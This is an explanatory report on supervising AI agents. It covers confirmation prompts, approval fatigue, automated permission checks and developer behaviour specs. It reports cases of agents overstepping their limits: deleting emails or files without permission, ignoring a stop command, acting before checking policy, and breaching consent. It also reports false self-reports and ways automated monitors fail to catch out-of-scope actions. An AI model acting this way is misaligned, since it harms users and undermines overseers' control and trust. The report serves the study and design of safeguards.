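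### Showing departures and asking again

A product can show where an agent departed from the approved plan by comparing the plan with the log and marking each step as done, changed, skipped or added. It need not mark every extra action. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an automated judge is told to ignore retries and extra actions unless they replace or prevent a planned step. The judge also needs evidence that the agent carried out a step and did not merely mention it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) is stricter about omissions, counting a skipped step as a failure even if the final result is unaffected.

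When an agent announces a new plan, both methods compare its later work with the new plan. This makes sense for testing agents, but in a product, an agent could replace the approved plan with its own, follow the new one perfectly and show no departures. A product should therefore compare the work with the last plan the user approved, and preserve the record of what the agent has already done. Plover, a tool described in *Task-State Governance* (2026), lets users revise parts of a plan but keeps the completed steps as a fixed history.

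Some changes to the plan need a new decision from the user. Magentic-UI asks for approval whenever it needs a new plan. Three of its twelve test users found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves. A better rule is to ask again when the change goes beyond what the user has agreed to. In the inbox task, the agent could retry a failed search or look for a moved button without asking. It should ask if it finds another 3,000 newsletters, needs to open an account that was not in the plan, would have to pay a fee, or learns that an assumption was false.

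An agent can continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer. The procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires an agent with an important unresolved choice to ask before it does any work that depends on the answer. The inbox agent could keep archiving newsletters while the user decides about the phone contract.

Software outside the agent can enforce simple limits, such as a cap of 400 emails or a ban on payments. It cannot easily tell that an assumption has failed, so the agent has to notice this and decide to ask the user. Product settings can discourage asking. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, although Claude still asks them when the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. Someone who approves a plan and switches to auto mode should therefore include the stopping conditions in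 the request, for example "ask me first if cancelling would affect any other service".

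## Asking the user to confirm an action

An instruction such as "ask me first if cancelling would affect any other service" works only if the agent notices that it applies. A confirmation step is more dependable because the software around the agent holds certain kinds of tool call, such as payments or deletions, until the user approves or refuses them. The user sees the specific action and its real target while they can still prevent it. Whether they stop a bad action depends on what the confirmation prompt shows and how many prompts they have already answered.

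### What the prompt should show

If the inbox agent is about to press "cancel" on the video company's account page, a prompt reading "Allow browser click?" doesn't tell the user what they would be approving. A usable prompt could read: "Cancel your video subscription? It will stop on 30 June. You can rejoin, but at £10.99 a month instead of £7.99. Your settings require approval for any change to a payment." The user learns the action and its target, its effect, how far they could undo it, and why the agent is asking.

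Many confirmation prompts don't show what effect an action will have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on their files. Reading the command closely may not help, because a short command can start a long script that the prompt doesn't display.

The effect of an action can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

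The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
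| The same facts, linked together, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

People given more information refused more harmless requests as well as more unsafe ones, but they also got better at telling the two apart (d' rose from about 1.3 with the shortest prompt to 1.8 with the last). Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a request was unsafe because of a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the prompt stated the combined effect.

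A statement of an action's effect is also only as accurate as the software that determines it. In a separate test, the monitoring software built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the prompt omits the most important fact and looks reassuring. The researchers take the details of the action from the software's own record because the agent's description might be wrong, and the software checks again if those details change after the user approves them.

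Telling users why the software is asking for confirmation helps them notice a request that doesn't fit the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected requests, and 67.3% were less willing to approve one that didn't fit the task. The reason shown should be the rule that triggered the prompt, because an argument written by the agent could persuade the user to approve. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for the same reason.

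### What happens after the fiftieth prompt

A well-written prompt helps only if the user reads it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. About a third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Researchers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

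Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but send back plans far more often than they reject those prompts. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, users can have a high approval rate whether they review well or badly. To tell which, Anthropic tested whether people would catch a planted error. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

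Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that Auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they make up more of the later group. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even near the start, more than four in five testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

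With so many testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is less clear that the trial represents ordinary use. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it promotes auto mode in the same announcement as a way to get more work done. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the trial, so we can't calculate d' for either.

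Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But if the system flagged auto mode sessions for smaller problems, serious harm would make up a smaller share of them even when both modes caused the same amount overall. Users also chose their own mode and may have done different work in each.

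The check did worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves, so the test can't show that the check does better than people. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

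Anthropic wrote in March that someone who already reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off with the check. In August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Both statements are consistent with the trial, because few testers were reviewing carefully.

### Why players of a game caught more

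In a public browser game, players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

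| Study | Who reviewed | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Paid testers | One request per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | Volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | People outside the software industry | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters' game | Anyone who played | About 34% | About 67% |

The rarity of the bad requests probably explains much of this difference. People who keep encountering errors start to look for them, but a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that looking is a waste of time. The game also warned players about the threats and deducted points for approving them, while the testers had no warning and no penalty for a wrong click.

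The difficulty of the commands matters too. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that reached beyond the task, for example to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often, which 64.7% of players approved, had a familiar name, and its harmful effect appeared only in the history just above the prompt. But difficulty can't explain the low rate in Anthropic's trial, where the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The bad requests in the table also vary in severity. Yan's include telephoning an airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed.

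Being on guard also led players to block safe commands. In the game, 45% refused a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. The game shows how many threats people can recognise when they are looking for them. Anthropic's trial is probably a better guide to everyday use, where threats are rare and come without warning, although people have more at stake in their own work.

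Salerno and colleagues recount research showing that people pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs automatically because the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate, and a 2013 study in which the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Agent prompts start at a disadvantage to browser warnings because many appear only because the action is of a certain type, so a prompt by itself is hardly evidence that anything is wrong. A browser usually shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, such as an invalid security certificate.

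### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A prompt prevents harm only if the action is unwanted and the user stops it. This gives a simple rule. Ask when:

chance the action is unwanted × loss if it goes ahead × catch rate > cost of the interruption

Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of being unwanted, and interrupting the user to confirm it takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour.

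| Catch rate | Benefit if the loss would be $2,000 | Benefit if the loss would be $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | 2.3 cents |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $1.36 | 0.3 cents |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | $0.50 | 0.1 cents |

With a careful reviewer, the $2,000 prompt saves much more than the interruption costs. It is still worthwhile with an average tester from the trial, but after 50 prompts the benefit only just covers the interruption. When the loss is $5, a prompt isn't worthwhile with any reviewer, because even catching every unwanted action would save only 2.5 cents per prompt on average. With a 90% catch rate, the chance that the $5 action is unwanted would have to exceed 11% to justify asking.

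The rule is a simplified form of one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes an email assistant that estimated how likely a user was to want a meeting scheduled. It did nothing when the probability was low, went ahead when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. The two thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. They could also change with the circumstances, since an unwanted interruption does more harm to someone concentrating on other work.

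The rule treats each prompt separately, but prompts affect one another. If a product shows 50 trivial prompts before an important one, and the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% as it did in the trial, the benefit of the $2,000 prompt falls from $1.70 to $0.50. The trivial prompts also cost $25 in interruptions. A designer should therefore leave out a prompt that barely passes the rule.

The rule also leaves out what is lost when a user refuses a harmless action, and it depends on a probability that nobody knows exactly. Some losses are hard to quantify, such as the harm from sending a private message to the wrong person. The rule is still useful for comparing prompts, because a designer who is quite unsure of the numbers can see that cancelling a subscription needs a prompt more than archiving a newsletter does.

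A mistake in a long task also wastes time because everything that followed it has to be redone. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total time spent confirming, finding errors and repeating work. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the model's intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Zhou and colleagues were writing about agents that completed only around 30% of multi-step tasks correctly, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

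### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to ask only about actions that the user can't reverse. Actions that are easy to undo usually cause only a small loss, so the inbox agent could archive newsletters freely but would have to ask before permanently deleting anything. GitHub's coding agent has a similar limit. According to Salerno and colleagues, it can save its changes to a separate branch of a project but can't push them directly to the main one.

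A product that asks only about irreversible actions would let an agent read any file without asking, because reading changes nothing. Of Salerno's respondents, 98.1% were more comfortable with read-only permissions, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Software can also put an action in the wrong category. Yan had a language model use tools' descriptions to sort them by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the banned category.

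Grouping similar actions saves a lot of time. At $0.50 each, separate prompts for 400 newsletters would cost $200 in attention. One prompt for the whole group costs little more than any other, but the user could easily miss a school notice on the list. A better prompt would let the user approve the clear cases together and show the doubtful ones separately, for example "Archive 394 newsletters? Six other messages may be personal." This depends on the agent or the software being able to identify the doubtful ones.

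Users can also set standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "always ask before sending". Yan compared this approach with having users approve every action and with having a model approve routine actions and refer the rest to the user. Before the simulated day began, 35 of the 113 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

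Standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% when people approved every action and 53.9% when a model shared the work. Participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but fewer prompts did not make them more careful. The reason is unclear from Yan's study, but they may have felt that choosing the rules had already dealt with the risk.

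An approval in this study was not always a mistake, since a participant who let the assistant buy $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. The money was also imaginary, and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group separately, after the random assignment. But participants with standing rules matched their own earlier preferences no better than those who shared the work with a model.

Outside the laboratory, permission rules tend to become too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Some of these users probably cared more about stopping the prompts than about permitting the commands. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise that products not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

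### Letting software approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions during a run. By the end of that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had each introduced a second model that can approve actions in the user's place. The second model still blocks some actions, unlike plain auto-approve, which more people turn on as they gain experience.

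Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It has since made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283. In October it announced that most Claude apps would also default to auto mode for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

As Anthropic explained in March, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, since users can inspect and reverse the edits later. A separate model judges most other actions from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reasons about anything the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overreach that got through rose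 from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted that increase in exchange for far fewer interruptions. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. In manual mode, the user must approve any action that goes beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a reviewing agent makes that decision while the sandbox stays the same. The OpenAI paper illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals, so the user had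 to step in only three times instead of 720.

In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and checks only the actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's other agents worked differently in tests in May and June 2026. In Codex, the automated reviewer was off by default. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. But in agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

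An independent test found a serious weakness in the automated checks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the agent also tried to delete a colleague's, and the check approved the deletion.

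Across all tasks, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. They were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and using stronger models did not solve this problem. The checks' d', which measures how well they distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones, was close to zero.

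The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests, the checks missed 8–26% of these actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action.

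These tasks may have been harder to check than ordinary work, because the benchmark's rules often went beyond what the user had written. The added limits were also complete, whereas real users would forget some. Even so, the results help explain why Anthropic's check stopped 89% of commands in one test and under half in another. The commands in the first test looked dangerous in almost any setting. But a check can't distinguish deleting a colleague's old files from deleting the user's own without information about whose files the user meant.

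Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because only the user knows what they intended. The trial suggests that people seldom apply this knowledge when clicking through prompts. Writing it into the request may help more. For example, a user could tell the inbox agent to "cancel only services that I pay for myself, and leave the family plan alone".

### Trusting a check that nobody sees

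A user who approves each action has at least seen what the agent was going to do. With an automated check, the user mostly sees the actions it blocks. A month without trouble could mean that the check works well, that the agent rarely attempts anything harmful, or that the user hasn't yet noticed the damage. To decide whether to trust the check, the user therefore has to rely largely on other people's tests of it.

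Those tests provide little evidence for the check, because nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to attack its models with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check.

Users can learn from blocked actions if the product explains them. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. One engineer there told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, that when the check stopped an action, the agent had been drifting from the original request. Users can judge from such cases whether the check is too strict, but not whether it wrongly approved other actions.

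Users may also believe they are still approving each action when they are not. The Claude chatbot offered a setting called "Needs approval", but Michael and Roesner found that it sometimes approved actions without asking. Once, it created an email draft and later explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They could stop this only by blocking the tool or removing its access. A draft does little harm, but someone who thinks they see every action has no reason to look for ones they missed. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for its automated reviewer.

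Users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are protected. In Yan's study, people with standing rules blocked a third less overreach than those who approved every action, but the two groups' ratings of control did not differ reliably. A product should therefore state when a model, rather than the user, approves an action and what the model doesn't check.

Users can also keep the most important decisions for themselves. Claude Code applies a user's explicit "ask" and "deny" rules before the automated check. Several customers Vorwerck interviewed divide the work this way. An engineer at Gusto verifies each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. An inbox user could let the automated check handle newsletters and require a prompt before every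 cancellation. Someone who cancels three subscriptions a year would see that prompt three times, too rarely to get into the habit of clicking through it.

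## When the agent asks and what it says it did

A required confirmation prompt appears before every cancellation, even if the agent no longer has the requirement in its context. An instruction such as "check with me before you cancel anything" works only if the model retains and follows it. Both can produce the same pause and question on the screen, so even after being asked correctly ten times, a user may not know which protection they have.

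Stopping, staying within the request and reporting can likewise depend on the product or on the model:

| What the user wants | Enforced by the product | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | The software holds the tool call until the user approves | The model decides that it needs to ask |
| Stop when told | A button ends the run or cuts off the agent's access | The model reads "stop" and complies |
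| Stay within the request | The agent's account can read email but cannot delete it | The model follows "only make suggestions" |
| Report truthfully | The software logs each tool call | The model writes the closing message |

Software can enforce "never delete" but not "never delete anything I would miss", because the second rule depends on what the user cares about. Developers publish rules for how their models should handle such decisions.

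### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

The model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. The model can also offer a safer alternative, but must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

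The Spec also covers side effects, which are consequences of the agent's work beyond what the user asked for. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), explains that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request implies. Until October, no instruction could override the rule on side effects. OpenAI has now changed this so that a user's explicit instruction can, which means someone who writes "delete whatever you like and don't bother me" may be giving up this protection. The October version also added a principle that the model must cooperate when an authorised person pauses, corrects or shuts it down, and no instruction can override that principle.

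According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the Spec the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but acknowledges that those in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character and less on rules of action than the Model Spec does, and Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has widened that difference. The constitution published in January 2026 asks Claude to stay within what people have authorised and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid unnecessary waits, for instance by making choices that people can reverse. But it should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

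Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

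### "Delete my old emails"

Suppose a user tells the inbox agent to "delete my old emails". The request doesn't explain how old an email has to be, whether receipts and letters from the bank count, or whether "delete" means moving messages to the trash or erasing them. Applied to this request, the three sets of rules might lead to the following behaviour:

| Developer | Most relevant rule | What the agent might do |
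|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State the assumption or ask, and get specific permission for burdens the request doesn't imply | Propose "older than two years" as the limit and ask separately about the bank letters |
| Anthropic | Prefer reversible choices, and take special care before destructive actions | Move the clear cases to the trash, then ask before erasing anything |
| Microsoft (draft) | Put human control above finishing the task | Leave the doubtful emails alone and report that the task is unfinished |

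Under all three rules, an agent would fail if it erased ten years of mail because the user said "old", but in less extreme cases each rule allows more than one reasonable choice. An agent that asks about every sender is tiresome, and one that moves 3,000 emails to the trash and explains how to get them back may have done what the user wanted. Microsoft's draft gives less guidance here than it seems to, because an agent that guesses what "old" means isn't working around a rule.

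Developers have foreseen this kind of mistake, but agents still make it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that is asked to "organize my files" and deletes what it takes to be duplicates. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a test by Yubin Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, did a clean-up job by deleting every file it found, including the only copy of a password file for a live system.

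### When Claude stops by itself

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used Claude to classify Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

The researchers sorted the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The five most common were:

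| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only the last of these is the kind of stop a confirmation step would produce. Most of the others are about how to do the work or what the agent needs to continue. These figures provide little evidence that Claude would ask before deleting something, though a developer who sees it ask many sensible questions about approach could easily conclude that it would.

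The figures also don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as plan mode may affect the figures. A complex task contains more decisions than a simple one, so an agent that asked about a random 5% of its decisions would also ask more questions on complex tasks. To judge the timing, researchers would need to identify the moments when Claude should have asked, including those when it carried on, and count how often it did ask. They would also need to count the questions it didn't need to ask. These counts would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate, as before, but with the agent reviewing its own actions.

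### A lost instruction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to SmarterArticles, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

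The likely cause is that Yue's instruction disappeared when the software condensed her mail. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a task produces more text than fits, the software condenses the older part into a summary, and the agent continues from that. If the summary reads "the user wants to clear out this inbox", the agent no longer has an instruction to wait.

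Yue told the agent to stop, and it kept going. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN" to the computer it was running on. Her request to wait and her order to stop were both messages to the model, so they depended on the model acting on them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported failures and finds that, in incidents where agents had relatively little autonomy, control most often failed this way, through the same means that people used to instruct the agent.

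Yue had requested a pause, but nothing enforced it. If the agent's account had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have led to an error message at most. A confirmation step on the delete tool would also have held the first deletion, regardless of what the summary left out. A stop button that ended the program, or a way to withdraw its access to the mailbox, would have worked whether or not the model followed instructions. Weeks of successful use on the test inbox could not show that the pause was unenforced, because a requested pause works as well as an enforced one while the request is still in the agent's context.

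An enforced pause works only if the user refuses the bad action, and people in Yan's study often approved overreaching ones. It also covers only the tools someone thought to restrict. A requested pause can cover things that software cannot recognise, such as an email that looks like junk but comes from a relative. The two work best together, with a hard block on deletion and an instruction telling the agent which messages to ask about.

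### One run in five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority when nothing enforces its limits. The researchers, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user allowed. They turned these into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

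Each task had a written description of the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The agents worked in a simulated environment where the forbidden actions were technically possible, but there was always a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered a warning.

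The researchers tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. This produced 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged each run from the stored records, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 97.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate varied considerably:

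| Model | Runs that exceeded authority | Lowest and highest configuration | Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent asked before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5–19.9% | 95.7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7–21.7% | 95.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8–21.3% | 83.1% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2–26.6% | 94.8% | 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its bounds nearly twice as often in its worst configuration as in its best, so a user can't judge an agent by its model alone. Across the 24 configurations, the rate of overstepping was uncorrelated with the rate of task completion. The overall rate of overstepping was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%), though GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more.

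In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions. Ordinary pressures included a vague request, a tempting item next to the ones the user had mentioned, and a collection so large that an early instruction got lost, which seems to have happened to Yue.

The 19.2% figure comes from tasks based on situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Most everyday requests don't invite overstepping in this way, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. But the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping. Runs also lasted about five minutes at most, which leaves out the long tasks in which agents are more likely to lose an instruction. Some of the overstepping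 did no direct harm. The paper opens with an agent that was asked only for suggestions but archived several email threads and deleted some promotions, none of which the user needed. The user still learned that the agent would act without permission, and the next batch might have included something important.

A smaller experiment suggests that overstepping is partly predictable. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of these sets of three would have included at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. The same agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on certain tasks and handle others reliably. A user whose agent has once turned "suggest" into "do" has reason to expect it to happen again with similar requests, and to restrict the agent's access for those.

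### Asking too late

In the same study, agents that asked the simulated user a question before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0%) than those that didn't (21.6%). The gap remained when the researchers controlled for differences between models, harnesses and types of task. But asking may not have caused the gap, because agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to notice.

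In the 1,315 runs where the agent exceeded the user's authority, it asked a question before its first forbidden action in only 99. In another 214 it asked only after that action, and in the rest it never asked. A user who gets a polite question may therefore assume that the agent has been careful so far, when it has already done something forbidden.

The simulated user also made asking more effective than it would be in practice, because it refused every forbidden action an agent proposed. Real users approve many such actions. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking.

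Agents that look for the rules can also act too early. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests business agents in simulated situations where an action is only sometimes authorised. In more than 99% of 6,246 runs, the agent looked something up before it acted. But in 32.8% of the runs where the action was not authorised, it did harm before it had enough evidence to decide. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the previous study, did this in 7.2% of such runs. It usually read the policy first and rarely opened protected information at the same time.

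Among runs in which agents gathered enough evidence before acting, the four strongest configurations made the right decision in at least 97% of unauthorised cases. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed models did so in only 55–60%. These figures suggest that much of the danger with the strongest models comes from acting before they have finished checking, but they don't prove that more checking would fix the problem, because these runs may have involved easier cases. A product could address this by blocking the action until the agent has read the relevant policy.

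An agent can read a rule and still break it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for patients, a long job with many steps that require consent. The agents had a guide explaining when to get consent, and they read it in 76% of runs. They still breached permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't read it. Some agents scheduled care without the patient's permission, and some sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them.

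When agents reached every required outcome but broke a rule, they took longer than when they broke none (80 steps against 56), so they weren't breaking rules to save effort. Part of the difference may be that longer runs give agents more chances to go wrong. The first breach typically came 42% of the way through, so a user who supervised only the final steps would have missed most first breaches. Neither a quick run nor a thorough-looking one is good evidence that the agent respected the user's limits.

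### When the agent's report is false

Agents can be wrong about what they have done and what they can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a user who asked Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, about location data. The chatbot replied, "I do not have access to your location information", and then named the nearest McDonald's. A user who believed the first answer would have had no reason to look for a setting to turn off location sharing.

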